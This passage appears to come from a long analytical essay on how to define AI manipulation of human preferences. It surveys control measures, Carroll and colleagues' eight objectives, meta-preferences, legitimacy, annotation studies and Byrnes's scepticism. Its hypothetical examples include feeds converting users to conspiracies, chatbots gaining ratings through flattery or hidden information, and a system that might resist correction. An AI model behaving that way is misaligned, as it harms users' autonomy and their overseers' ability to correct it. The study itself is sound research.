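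Suppose a user can set an assistant to paint a wall red or blue. If the assistant always adopts her setting, the measure is 1 bit. If it always talks her into red, the measure is 0. If it tries to talk her into red and succeeds half the time, the measure is about 0.32 bits.

Because the calculation starts from the person's initial policy, it can detect some changes of mind. A feed might leave its off switch working but change the minds of all the users who were going to press it. Those users would have the same controls as before, but their initial policies would make no difference to what the feed later did.

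Turner explains the intuition with shoes. After honest persuasion, people who like red or blue shoes buy the color they prefer. If they all buy red regardless of preference, someone has manipulated them. The closed shop example fits this well, because a woman who had wanted the walk more than the bread would still have gone out.

But good advice can also lead everyone to do the same thing. When a firefighter shouts that a building is on fire, almost everyone leaves, whatever their other goals. Turner answers that people can ignore persuasion if they try, so it doesn't reduce what they could do. The definition then depends on which policies a person is able to follow. Janice's father manipulated her if she couldn't have ignored the guilt, and only persuaded her if she could. To calculate this, we would need to know the limits of her willpower, and people disagree about such limits in much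 the same cases where they disagree about manipulation.

Turner's toy example builds the difference between persuasion and manipulation into the model. One of the assistant's actions, "persuade", fails against a person who is determined to choose her own colour. Another, "manipulate", has a fixed chance of overriding whatever she does. A reader objected that building manipulation into the model requires a definition of it, and that a system would be free to use anything the definition left out. Turner replied that he was offering an interesting measurement, not a solution. The reply is fair, but someone must still describe the manipulation before we can measure how much control the manipulator takes away.

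A system can also score well while treating people badly. It could do the opposite of every instruction and still score well, because its policy would still depend on theirs. Turner adds that it could kill the person just before making the change she had asked for. He doesn't think it would be safe for a capable AI system to maximise the measure.

### Changing how preferences form

Another proposal compares the process before and after someone interferes with it. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, starts from the theorem in welfare economics that, under certain conditions, a government can achieve any efficient distribution of goods by redistributing wealth and then relying on markets. A distribution is efficient if nobody could be better off without someone else being worse off. The theorem takes preferences as given, and Perrier asks what happens if an AI system can change them after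 the government redistributes wealth but before people spend it. People may then want to buy different goods from those the government planned for.

Perrier represents the formation of preferences as a mapping

Φ: H → preferences

H is the set of histories a person could have, where a history includes everything they learn or live through, and Φ assigns a set of preferences to each history. A "manipulation externality" is an action by someone else that replaces Φ with a different mapping, Φ′. An externality is normally a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside a transaction, such as smoke from a factory. A manipulation externality changes the preferences we would use to work out the cost.

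The drift model of the gardening man shows the difference between changing a history and changing the mapping. The videos are part of his history, and Φ is the mapping that turns them into preferences. Suppose a group changes Φ by keeping him short of sleep, so that his interest in conspiracies doubles with each video instead of growing by half. The same four videos then raise it from 0.2 to 3.2 instead of 1.01.

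This reading correctly counts the brainwashers as manipulators and excludes the friend with news of the shop. But it also excludes the conspiracy feed, which only adds videos to a history. Perrier clearly wants to include such cases, since one of the paper's examples of manipulation is content tailored to shift beliefs or tastes. We could include them by letting Φ describe how the man will respond to anything he sees from now on, which the videos have changed, but every good lesson would then change Φ too.

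Perrier deals with lessons by exempting changes that come from public information or from a person's own "admissible learning", but the definition doesn't explain what makes learning admissible, which is most of what we wanted to know. It also exempts changes that people anticipated or were compensated for, and changes after which a person can afford nothing they would rather have than what the plan gave them. These exemptions make sense for judging whether an economic plan will still work, but they would be strange in a general account of manipulation. Janice could easily have anticipated her father's guilt trip and still been manipulated by it, and a man who has been brainwashed may go on buying the same groceries.

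Even with a list of admissible kinds of learning, we would still have to find out whether Φ had changed. At any moment a person has one history and one set of preferences, which is a single point on the mapping. If the man now prefers conspiracies, we can't tell from his preferences alone whether he has had a new history or acquired a new Φ. The theorem requires that institutions be able to detect any welfare-relevant departure from the plan, but Perrier gives no method for finding out whether Φ has changed.

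An experiment could recover part of the mapping. Researchers could show the same videos to two similar groups, keep one short of sleep, and compare the results. This would show the average difference but not what happened to any one person. They could also test how someone responds to new information before and after the suspected manipulation. If a careful rebuttal used to change the man's mind and no longer does, the way he forms his views has probably changed.

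A student who has taken a statistics course would also no longer be persuaded by some things that used to persuade her, such as a striking anecdote about a miracle cure, so her Φ has changed too. We would call her change an improvement because she now responds better to evidence, but the man may be just as convinced that he has learned to see through rebuttals.

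## Which preferences should judge a change in preferences

The statistics student and the man who now dismisses rebuttals will both say that they have improved. But a person may reject a change beforehand and welcome it afterwards, so even if we leave the judgement to them, we have to decide which of their verdicts counts.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman who expects to inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise that she will refuse if he ever changes his mind. If he asks for her consent in middle age, she must either break the promise she made to him as a young man or refuse what he now wants.

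Richard Pettigrew proposes a compromise in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). Roughly, a person should take a weighted average of the preferences of their past, present and future selves, and choose whatever scores best by that average.

We can try this on Bob, whom the system can turn into a believer in conspiracies. If it shows him conspiracies on k of three evenings, natural Bob's total is 30 − 110k and the believer's is 200k − 300. If natural Bob's weight is w, the average is

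w(30 − 110k) + (1 − w)(200k − 300)

Each extra evening of conspiracies changes this by 200 − 310w. The system should therefore show them every evening if w is below about 0.65, and never if w is above that. Somebody has to choose w, and the two Bobs would choose differently. The threshold also depends on both Bobs using the same scale. If we multiply natural Bob's scores by ten, the threshold falls to about 0.15.

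This calculation gives weight to the believer's preferences even if the system never converts Bob. Counting only the selves who will actually exist would let the system change the result by converting him.

### Eight objectives for one changing person

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for a system that acts on behalf of someone whose preferences change. In the table, R_θ(t) is the score the person gives step t when in cognitive state θ, and P_noop is a probability under the inaction policy. The sums run over all H steps, and the system maximises their expected value.

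| Objective | What the system aims for | Whose preferences count |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Highest Σ_t R_{θ_t}(t) | The person's at each moment |
| Final reward | Highest Σ_t R_{θ_H}(t) | The person's at the end |
| Initial reward | Highest Σ_t R_{θ_0}(t) | The person's at the start |
| Natural shifts reward | Highest Σ_t Σ_θ P_noop(θ_t = θ) R_θ(t) | Those the person would have had without the system |
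| Constrained real-time reward | Highest Σ_t R_{θ_t}(t) among policies that leave the probability of every preference trajectory as it is under inaction | The person's at each moment |
| Myopic reward | Highest R_{θ_t}(t) at each step, ignoring later steps | The person's at each moment |
| Privileged reward | Highest Σ_t R_{θ*}(t) | A set θ* that somebody has picked as correct |
| ParetoUD | A policy that is at least as good as inaction by every θ, and that no other such policy improves on | All those the person could come to have |

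The argument for real-time reward is that the person living through a moment seems the right one to judge it. Recommender systems that learn from clicks come close to this objective, because people click on what they want at the time. But over three evenings, real-time reward favours converting Bob, and it can go against a person's preferences even when her earlier and later preferences agree.

Suppose an app can put a woman in a cheerful mood that lasts until the next evening. In her ordinary mood, she scores an evening at 5 if the app leaves her alone and 0 if it cheers her up. In the cheerful mood she scores everything 20 points higher, so being left alone scores 25 and being cheered up scores 20. She prefers to be left alone in either mood. Over three evenings, leaving her alone gives a total of 5 + 5 + 5 = 15. Cheering her up on the first two evenings and leaving her alone on the third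 gives 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, so an app that maximizes the total will interfere.

The numbers come from Carroll and colleagues, but the story is not theirs. They concede that someone might side with the app because the woman reports higher scores. They would respect the preference her two selves share. That seems right, because a system that raises a person's scores against her constant wishes is hardly acting on her behalf.

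The motive for final reward is that people often understand events better in hindsight. But the system can choose the preferences a person will have when looking back. Real-time reward favours converting Bob only if there are at least three evenings. Final reward favours it even with one, because converted Bob scores that evening at 100, while natural Bob would have scored a quiet evening at 10.

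Carroll and colleagues see something similar in a common method of training chatbots, in which people compare finished answers and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. The raters judge an answer after it has affected them, so a chatbot can get better ratings by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. Final reward also favours the welcomed brainwashing more than any other objective does, because it judges the result by the preferences the group gave the man.

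Initial reward is the other extreme, because later changes in the person don't affect the score. One problem, as we have seen, is *reward lock-in*, which can occur even though the system may seem to have no reason to change the person. If Bob is a believer when the system learns his preferences, it keeps him a believer.

Lock-in can also involve keeping someone from a harmless experience. In the cooking game, a player who cares only about delivering plates will come to enjoy onions after delivering one. This change would be a loss by the player's initial preferences, so the robot has a reason to block the way to the pot, even when an onion would raise the team's score. In a more troubling example, a therapy chatbot learns what Charlie wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It then keeps encouraging those patterns, although he might soon have questioned them on his own.

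### The reluctant poet

Initial preferences can also favour changing the person, so lock-in is not the only danger. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would dislike it.

Suppose ambitious Derek scores each year as a poet at 10 and any other year at 0. Over ten years, the assistant earns 100 by his initial preferences if it makes him a poet at once and never lets him stop. In Carroll and colleagues' version, Derek scores each step at −10 once he is living that life, so he would score the last nine years at −90 in total. The assistant has changed his preferences in order to satisfy his initial ones, and it would do the same if the −10 were −1,000, because the later Derek's scores don't count toward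 its total.

Final reward has a stranger result, in which the assistant pushes Derek to write until the last step and then leaves him alone. Without encouragement he presumably gives up poetry and recovers his ambition, so at the end he approves of years he hated at the time.

The next table gives the best policy under each objective for Derek and for three earlier examples. Bob starts out natural, the reader of the news site starts out trusting it, and the woman with the AI personal trainer starts out tired. For the news site, publishing plain headlines counts as inaction.

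| Objective | Bob | Derek | News site | Trainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Plain headlines, then clickbait on the last day | Nudges her |
| Final | Converts him | Makes him a poet until the last step | Plain headlines | Nudges her |
| Initial | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Clickbait | Leaves her alone |
| Natural shifts | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Clickbait | Leaves her alone |
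| Constrained real-time | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Plain headlines | Leaves her alone |
| Myopic | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Clickbait while the reader trusts the site | Leaves her alone |
| Privileged | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* |
| ParetoUD | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Plain headlines | Leaves her alone |

Natural shifts reward is meant to avoid lock-in by changing which preferences judge the system over time. It scores each step by the preferences the person would have had by then without the system. If Bob starts as a believer, he would recover after one evening alone, so his preferences as a believer score only the first evening and his natural preferences score the rest. The system therefore shows him conspiracies on the first evening and then stops.

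But Derek's natural evolution is to go on dreaming about poetry, so this objective makes him a poet too. It also ties people to whatever they would have become anyway, so if a man would have picked up a prejudice from his neighbours, the system will serve that prejudice.

Constrained real-time reward forbids any departure from the natural evolution of preferences. This makes the system safe but rules out much teaching and therapy.

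Myopic reward makes a system ignore the future, in the hope that it won't exploit its power over the future. This protects Bob, who objects at once, but fails whenever the harm comes later, as with clickbait and with Derek. As we saw earlier, regular retraining can also undo the short-sightedness, for example when a recommender picks each video by how long it predicts the user will then stay on the site.

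The remaining option, privileged reward, is to decide that one set of preferences is correct and use it throughout. If we picked natural Bob's, for instance, the system would leave him alone. This works well when somebody picks well, but we wanted the objective to determine which preferences to use. Even when the choice is sensible, acting on the chosen preferences can cause the person to lose them. If we decide that Derek's ambition expresses who he really is, the assistant makes him a poet and he loses the ambition.

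### A veto for every possible self

Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD to avoid choosing among a person's selves. A policy π is *unambiguously desirable* if every reachable set of preferences ranks it at least as high as inaction:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ

EU_θ(π) is the expected total score of policy π when R_θ scores every step. Inaction always passes this test, because replacing π with π_noop makes the two sides of the inequality equal for every θ. The system therefore always has at least one policy it may follow.

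Sometimes other policies pass too. Taylor is undecided between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an AI system could talk Taylor into either. The undecided Taylor scores each career at 10 and staying undecided at 0. Taylor the cook would score cooking at 10, teaching at 5 and staying undecided at 0, while Taylor the teacher would score teaching above cooking. The three versions of Taylor disagree about which career is best, but all of them prefer either career to staying undecided, so the system may encourage either.

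The "Pareto" part of the objective then rules out inaction. A policy is *Pareto efficient* if no other policy that passes the test is at least as good by every set of preferences and better by at least one. Leaving Taylor stuck is worse by all three sets, so the system has to act. The objective doesn't determine which career the system should encourage, and that is a large decision to leave to an arbitrary tie-break.

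ParetoUD never adds one self's points to another's, so the selves' scores don't need a common scale. Multiplying natural Bob's scores by ten would not change the result, whereas the same change moved the threshold for the weighted average a long way.

The drawback is that if even one reachable self strictly prefers inaction to every alternative, only inaction passes. Natural Bob, for example, scores every other policy below inaction. Two selves can also together rule out every alternative, if each objects to whatever the other would accept. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when a system has no unambiguously good action available, we may need to ask whether to build it.

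Unambiguous desirability gives the right answer for the welcomed brainwashing as long as the man would have objected beforehand, because his later thanks don't override that objection. The requested shield is harder. If the propaganda would have converted the woman, her converted self is one of her reachable selves, and that self would rather have had no shield. Her objection stops the assistant from providing it, even though she would exist only if the propaganda succeeded. A more persuasive system can reach more selves, so it has to avoid more possible vetoes. If it could turn someone into a fanatic who objected to all its help, it could never help that person.

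A system can also pass the test using bad methods. All of Taylor's selves want Taylor to have a career, so a system might pass even if it used invented job statistics to frighten Taylor into teaching. Taylor's scores could include a penalty for lying, but the model has no explicit meta-preferences, so Taylor cannot directly object to how a change of mind came about.

### Preferences about one's own preferences

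People have opinions about their preferences and how they change. Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that we cannot separate welcome shifts from manipulative ones without knowing these opinions. Knowing that a recommender caused a shift is not enough, in their view, because the user may be glad of it.

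A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. Someone with a guilty pleasure likes something but wishes they didn't, and someone who dislikes exercise may also dislike that about themselves. These meta-preferences concern present tastes, but others concern future ones. For example, someone who hates mushrooms may want to come to enjoy them because they feel they are missing out on good food. A recommender that gradually gave them the taste would help them. But people with a guilty pleasure don't necessarily want to lose it, so a system that tried to remove it could be overstepping.

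Meta-preferences may explain why many people would accept the AI trainer but not the conspiracy feed, even though the numbers are the same in both cases. The tired woman doesn't want to exercise, but she may well want to be someone who does. Natural Bob neither wants conspiracies nor wants to want them. Franklin and colleagues sensibly caution that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. If the woman has a faint wish to be sporty and an overwhelming wish to sleep, the trainer should probably let her sleep.

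People also have preferences about how their preferences change, which Ashton and Franklin call *preference-change preferences*. The author who hates mushrooms might be glad to acquire the taste from a good cook but appalled to acquire it under hypnosis. Janice may be willing to change her holiday plans for a good reason but object to changing them out of guilt. Her objection doesn't depend on the guilt being hidden, and Ashton and Franklin hold that we can manipulate people who know what we are doing and how it works.

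*Who's in Charge?* (2026) applies a test of this kind to real conversations with AI chatbots, looking for cases in which a chatbot distorted the user's values. Even if the user's position changed, its coding rules exempt genuine moral learning, in which the user reflects on the chatbot's view, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the result authentically represents their values. The rules also exempt cases in which correct facts lead naturally to different values, as when someone learns how a farm treats its hens and gives up eggs. Regretting an action only because it turned out badly does not count as evidence of distortion.

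These rules seem reasonable for ordinary users, but the brainwashed man would meet at least one of the conditions for moral learning, because he sincerely feels that his new values are his own. He might also give a thoughtful account of how he came to accept the group's teaching, since the group has probably taught him one. A researcher with only a transcript would struggle to tell that account from real reflection.

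If we ask about his meta-preferences instead, the answer depends on when we ask. Before he joined, he did not want anyone to rebuild his values, but now he is glad of both his new values and how he got them. Ashton and Franklin expect meta-preferences to be more stable than ordinary ones. A nearby burger restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy, whereas a chronic illness might change both. That stability is useful against a feed that works by small temptations, but brainwashers deliberately target meta-preferences.

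### Legitimate change

Another approach is to judge the process of change directly, whatever the person thinks of the result. Nora Ammann takes this approach in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, arguing that values are malleable and that only some changes in them are legitimate. In her view, an AI system must neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones.

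Ammann takes "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it describes how an institution works and not whether its decisions are good. In her example, Daniel and Elsa both come to love jazz, but only Elsa's change is objectionable. There is nothing wrong with loving jazz, so the fault must lie in how Elsa came to love it. Ammann tentatively judges legitimacy by the degree of *self-determination* in the process, roughly how far the person directs their own change.

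Under this standard, the brainwashing is wrong even though the man is thankful for it, because the group isolated him and decided what he would come to value, so he directed very little of the change himself. Her ban on preventing legitimate change also applies to cases that would score well under a limit on influence, such as the robot that keeps the player away from onions.

Self-determination is harder to assess when a person helps cause their own change. The gardening man picked up his phone every evening and chose to keep watching. The feed selected the videos, but that may not be enough to say it directed the process, because a teacher also selects the reading for a course and her students may still determine their own views.

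One of Ammann's readers raised a case much like that of Parfit's nobleman. A person who fears what they will become might make a legal agreement to restrict their future self. They would be determining their own future, but also knowingly arranging for their future self to be frustrated. The reader didn't know whether to call this legitimate. Self-determination alone doesn't settle the question, because the young nobleman and the older one can both appeal to it. Ammann describes her account as preliminary.

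Another reader suggested that a change might be illegitimate if it leaves the person no way to change course, even if they endorse it now and would endorse it after ideal reflection. This seems a useful addition because it would count against a group that cuts its members off from everyone outside, without requiring us to decide whether their new values are good.

### What the person would want after reflection

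If a person's actual verdicts conflict, we could ask what they would think under ideal conditions. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, *coherent extrapolated volition*, would have an AI system act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. The older *ideal observer* theory in ethics uses a judge who is fully informed, imaginative, impartial and calm. Roderick Firth required the observer to know and perceive everything. In Carroll and colleagues' scheme, such idealised preferences would be a privileged θ*, probably one that no real person could reach.

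To test this on the welcomed brainwashing, we have to decide whether the man reflects before or after he joins the group. Before joining, he would probably reject the group's values if he studied it at length. After joining, he starts with different values and may also have learned to distrust the kinds of argument that would persuade him to leave. If he would reach the same conclusion either way, the starting point wouldn't matter and we would have a good standard. Otherwise, we would again have to choose between his judgment before joining and his judgment after.

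Byrnes doubts that we can count on such agreement. He worries that reflection may have no definite result, asks what share of people would arrive at true beliefs, and is not sure that we would be happy with any result. He also suspects that a system which steered people towards their idealised conclusions might not accept correction from those people as they are now. In that case the standard would be more a different goal for the system than a definition of manipulation. He says that he has not thought about these questions much, but the proposal needs answers to them.

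A less extreme case than the brainwashed man shows the problem. Suppose someone will read two long books, each of which makes its reader suspicious of the other. They will end up a socialist if they read one book first and a libertarian if they start with the other. More time doesn't help, because they reread each book with the other's warnings in mind. An adviser who hands them one book first moves them towards one of their idealised selves and away from the other.

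A commenter on Byrnes's post proposed averaging over the many courses that a person's reflection might take, and added that the person's values would have to determine which courses count. Including a course that begins with a month in a cult, for example, would give the cult a say in whether it is manipulative.

Franklin and colleagues also argue that to require calm, full information and plenty of time for reflection is already to prefer some ways of forming preferences over others. Some people feel most truly themselves when they are emotional and caught up in events, and they could reasonably refuse to let a calm, detached version of themselves overrule them. We would need to know their meta-preferences to say what their ideal reflection would be.

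### The regress and how to stop it

Meta-preferences are preferences, so someone can manipulate them too. Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender required to respect its users' meta-preferences might try to change those first, and could then change their ordinary preferences with their approval. They do not know how easy this would be.

We could then check whether the users approve of how their meta-preferences changed, but that approval is a preference of a still higher order. Ashton and Franklin place no limit on the number of orders, and each new check relies on a preference that the manipulator might already have influenced. In practice, most people probably have no settled preferences beyond the second or third order, so we would run out of preferences to check before we could rule out manipulation.

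One way to stop the regress is to ask people before they change. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender which could predict how an item would affect a user should ask the user's permission before showing it. They compare this with film classifications, which warn viewers about a film's content so that they can avoid it. The woman with the shield and the student of philosophy both requested what they received, but the brainwashed man never gave permission, and his later thanks do not replace it.

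Consent beforehand also has limits. A teacher can't fully explain how an argument will change a student's mind without giving the argument. Earlier manipulation may have shaped a person's decision about whether to consent, as when somebody who grew up in a cult refuses to hear anything against it. Honouring that refusal forever would be another kind of lock-in.

A manipulator can also get consent for a large change by asking for it in small steps. Suppose a man's sympathy for a political movement can run from 0 to 10, and at any time he would agree to move up by one point but no further. A recruiter who asks him ten times can move him from 0 to 10 with his consent at every step, even though at 0 he would have refused a move to 2. We could require that the man as he was at 0 consent to every step, but over a whole life that rule would let a boy of twelve veto what he may care about at forty.

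The other way is to require a person's different selves to agree. Unambiguous desirability is the strictest form, because it requires agreement from everyone the person could become. A milder version would consult only the person before the change and the person after it. It would no longer count the objection that blocked the shield, because the woman never becomes the convert who would object. She wants the shield at the start and, since it leaves her views unchanged, presumably still wants it at the end. The brainwashing still fails the test, because the man objects to it beforehand.

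Dora's case is more of a problem for the milder version. She was happy to read the restaurant reviews, and unless someone tells her how her acquaintance picked them, she may blame the kitchen rather than him for her bad dinner. Both her verdicts would then be favourable but uninformed. If we count only informed verdicts, we bring back some of the difficulties of full information and ideal reflection.

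Even when a person's earlier and later selves both know a good deal and agree about a change, their agreement doesn't always show whether the person was manipulated. Suppose a novice enters a monastery and a recruit enters a cult, each hoping to become a different person, and ten years later both are grateful. If we think only the cult manipulated its member, we have to point to something other than his approval before and after, such as what the cult told him before he joined or whether it would have let him leave.

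## Why clear cases do not yield a general rule

Most people would probably say that the cult manipulated its member and the monastery did not, even if they couldn't state the rule they were using. If people reliably recognise manipulation, researchers could work out the rule from enough clear cases. Several groups have asked people to label manipulation in dialogues, so we can check how reliably they recognise it.

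### How much people agree

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *MentalManip*, collected 4,000 dialogues between pairs of film characters. They counted it as manipulation when someone uses language to affect another person's state of mind or perception for their own benefit. Seventeen students labelled the dialogues, three students to each. They first answered whether a dialogue contained manipulation. If they said yes, they chose up to three techniques from a list of eleven, said whether there was a victim, and chose up to two of the victim's weaknesses, such as naivety or low self-esteem. On the first question, the published counts imply this split:

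| Students who saw manipulation | Dialogues |
|---|---|
| All three | 2,016 |
| Two | 802 |
| One | 283 |
| None | 899 |

The students were unanimous on 2,915 dialogues, or 73%. Some of that agreement would have occurred by chance, and a statistic called *Fleiss' kappa* corrects for this. If we pick two of a dialogue's three students at random, they always agree when the vote was unanimous, and they agree a third of the time when it was two to one. Over the whole collection, the probability that they agree is

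(2,915 + 1,085/3) / 4,000 ≈ 0.82

The students said yes 66% of the time, so two people answering at random at that rate would agree with probability 0.66² + 0.34² ≈ 0.55. Kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the students achieved:

(0.82 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55) ≈ 0.60

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 0.60 is conventionally considered moderate. Wang and colleagues searched the film scripts for suspicious material, partly with a list of phrases such as "you are too sensitive", so people would probably agree more often about everyday conversation.

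Students who agreed that a dialogue was manipulative did not always agree on which technique it used. In 268 of the 2,016 unanimous cases, no two students chose the same technique.

*SELF-PERCEPT* (Khanna, Seth and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar list of techniques to 220 group conversations from the reality show *Survivor*. Its five annotators reached a kappa of only 0.43. They found anger and shaming fairly easy to label but had trouble with accusation, denial and feigned innocence, probably because a transcript often lacks the facts needed to identify them. Someone feigning innocence says that any harm was an accident, but so does someone who caused harm by accident. Janice's father accuses her of selfishness over Brazil and of dishonesty over the embezzled money, and an annotator who doesn't know about the money can't tell which accusation is fair.

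Courtroom dialogues are difficult too, even though legal training might be expected to help with such questions. *CLAIM* (2025) reports an agreement score of 0.41 on which techniques a courtroom speaker used, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance. The researchers then tried to keep only the dialogues on which most annotators agreed. This makes the dataset cleaner, but it removes many of the cases where a general rule would be most useful.

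Raters disagree differently when asked how manipulative a dialogue is instead of whether it is manipulative. In *CogManip* (2026), people and an AI judge scored 1,680 dialogues. The AI judge's totals mostly fell between 20 and 40, while some people's ranged from 0 to 120. After the researchers put all the scores on a common scale, the correlation between the human and AI scores was 0.459. *CogManip* presents this as strong evidence that the two are consistent, because a correlation that large would almost never arise by chance in so many dialogues. But the AI judge's scores account for only about a fifth of the variation in the human scores (0.459² ≈ 0.21).

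Some disagreement comes from the concept itself. Wang and colleagues report that some students set a higher threshold for manipulation than others. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), people checked an automated scorer's labels for persuasion techniques in conversations between AI agents. They rejected about a third of the labels for manipulation, social engineering and commitment, compared with about a fifth for five other techniques. Both the scorer and the people had definitions and examples, but the examples were somewhat broader than the definitions. The scorer tended to follow the examples, so it counted reframing a finding as manipulation, while the people tended to follow the definitions.

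Annotators can agree more closely about narrower questions. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), annotators looked for 49 specific behaviours in conversations with AI companions. Thirty-six occurred often enough to estimate agreement, and their median alpha was 0.76. The material and the annotators differ from those in the other studies, so the comparison is rough. Narrow labels don't guarantee agreement, since the courtroom techniques were also narrow. Agreement may depend more on whether annotators can see the behaviour in the text or have to guess at a motive.

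None of these studies included the seven test cases. People may well agree more about those cases, because they state the motives and outcomes that a transcript often leaves out. The labels suggest that clear cases are common, but that a large minority of suspicious conversations are unclear.

### A list of forbidden methods

Stuart Armstrong (2018), in *The limits of corrigibility*, thinks an AI system could plausibly learn from examples to avoid tricks, threats, emotional abuse and slanted information. But forbidding only these widely recognised methods achieves little if the system can bring someone to the same conclusion through a pleasant one-hour conversation.

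Armstrong imagines a valet whose ageing employer is dividing his fortune among his grandnephews. The employer asks for the family photo albums, which are too long for him to look through. If the valet puts flattering pictures of one grandnephew on top, he is clearly manipulating the old man. It would be better to choose a representative selection, or to ask what the employer cares about and choose photos relevant to that.

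Suppose the employer says he cares only about kindness, but the valet knows that he also enjoys flattery and would admit it after gentle coaxing. The valet must either coax him, which is steering, or select photos by a standard he knows is incomplete. Or suppose the employer asks for help choosing a charity but has only a vague idea of what makes one good. The valet could draw his attention to administrative costs, animal welfare or moving stories. Each would fit the employer's existing values but lead him to a different choice.

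Armstrong concludes that we have to compare what the person comes to believe and value with an ideal version of that outcome, which requires knowing a great deal about human values. This conclusion may be too strong, since the valet would do better to describe the possible approaches and let his employer choose. But he still has to decide how to describe them, and a list of forbidden methods doesn't help him with that.

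### The same numbers with a different story

A mathematical rule might do better than a list because it could depend on a situation's structure instead of on particular methods. But situations with the same structure can call for different verdicts, as the conspiracy feed and the AI personal trainer do.

Suppose V is a rule that takes a Dynamic Reward MDP, M, and returns a verdict. The feed and the trainer have the same M, apart from names such as "conspiracies" and "exercise", which play no part in the calculation. Therefore

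M_feed = M_trainer, so V(M_feed) = V(M_trainer)

If the feed manipulates Bob and the trainer doesn't manipulate the tired woman, V is wrong about one of them. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the structure alone may sometimes not determine which objective is right for a system. They are discussing objectives, but the same reasoning applies to a definition of manipulation.

We could argue that the two cases deserve the same verdict. The tired woman scores the trainer's nudge at −100, the same score Bob gives the conspiracies, so she detests it. Perhaps we approve of the trainer only because we imagine a woman who partly wants the nudge. If she did, her scores should reflect that, and the two models would then have different numbers.

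This objection works less well for other versions of the story. Suppose a man drinks every evening, and his sister can either leave him alone or take him to a support group, which keeps him sober until the next evening. While drinking, he scores being left alone at 10 and the group at −100. While sober, he scores being left alone at −100 and the group at 100. These scores are the same as Bob's, and many people would want the sister to take him to the group even if they fully accepted the −100 as accurate.

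To break the tie, we need information that the model leaves out:

- *What the person believes.* The feed converts Bob by giving him false beliefs, while the support group need not. We could model beliefs separately and score each step as the person would if their beliefs were correct. Carroll and colleagues mention this option but point out that it still involves a value judgement.
- *What the person wants to want.* The drinker may wish that he didn't want to drink, while Bob has no wish to become a believer.
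- *Why the influencer acts.* The model says what the system can do but not what it is trying to achieve. The feed's owners want Bob to watch more, and the sister wants her brother to recover.
- *How the change happens, and whether the person can stop it.* In the model, an hour of argument and an hour of threats are the same action if they have the same scores and effects.

Any of these could distinguish the feed from the sister, but none works in every case. Information about beliefs doesn't separate the novice from the cult's recruit if the cult teaches nothing false, and neither does the wish to become someone else, since both men had it. A modeller could label each action "legitimate" or "illegitimate", but the rule was supposed to determine those labels.

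The argument therefore shows that this kind of model contains too little information, but not that every possible model does. A long enough description of each case might leave no ties.

### Byrnes's argument from free will

Byrnes is more pessimistic. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, he suggests that no exact rule fits our judgments about manipulation because we base them on a mistaken picture of how people make choices.

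1. *We call an act manipulated when we trace it back to someone else's free will.* If the woman stays at home because her friend lied about the shop to get company, we say this happened because of what the friend wanted. We assign blame in the same way. If someone tricks a stranger into robbing a bank, we hold the trickster at least partly responsible.

2. *This picture of free will is causally incoherent.* It treats a free choice as the start of a chain of causes, with nothing before it. But the woman's wish for bread depends on her hunger, her upbringing and the smell from the bakery, and the friend's wish for company has causes too. Wherever we stop tracing, there was something earlier.

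3. *"Counsel" and "manipulation" also express approval and disapproval.* They work a little like "firm" and "stubborn", which can describe the same person. Byrnes remarks that people buy a book called *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, not one about manipulating people into liking them. He connects this with free will, because we tend to treat the desires we are glad to have as our own and the others as intrusions.

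4. *So the concept may have no exact definition, or none useful for AI alignment.* By a useful definition, Byrnes means one that would still work when a very capable system optimised for it and came to understand people far better than we do.

He thinks the difficulty grows as a system gets better at understanding people. A programmer who can predict exactly what a piece of code will do doesn't wonder whether she is respecting its choices. A system that could predict people nearly as well might have little use for the distinction between advising and manipulating them.

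Byrnes offers the first premise, a claim about psychology, as his own analysis, not as an experimental result. It fits the lie about the shop well, but it fits the one-evening feed less well, because the gardening man seems to have been manipulated even though nobody wanted him to believe in conspiracies. Byrnes also thinks these intuitions about free will are partly specific to mainstream Western culture, which would limit what they can explain.

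The conclusion doesn't follow from the first three premises alone either, because a confused idea can have a precise counterpart. People once thought the sun moved around the earth, but astronomers can still define sunrise exactly. Byrnes accepts this point. He told a commenter that he discusses free will mainly to keep us open to the possibility that manipulation has no precise counterpart. We can be nearly certain that someone could define a sock, even if we don't know how, but he thinks we shouldn't be so confident about manipulation. Most of the support for his conclusion comes from the failure of the definitions he reviewed.

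### Definitions that do without free will

One commenter replied that we can describe deception without mentioning free will. In the commenter's example, A tells H falsehoods or partial truths that predictably give H incorrect beliefs, and H acts on those beliefs in a way that serves A's preferences. Byrnes answered that a single example may avoid the language of free will while our general idea of manipulation still depends on it.

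The commenter seems right about deception, but much manipulation, such as the guilt trip over Brazil, involves no false belief. The reply shows that some manipulation can be defined exactly. Although this is more than Byrnes's title suggests, it doesn't give his critics all they need.

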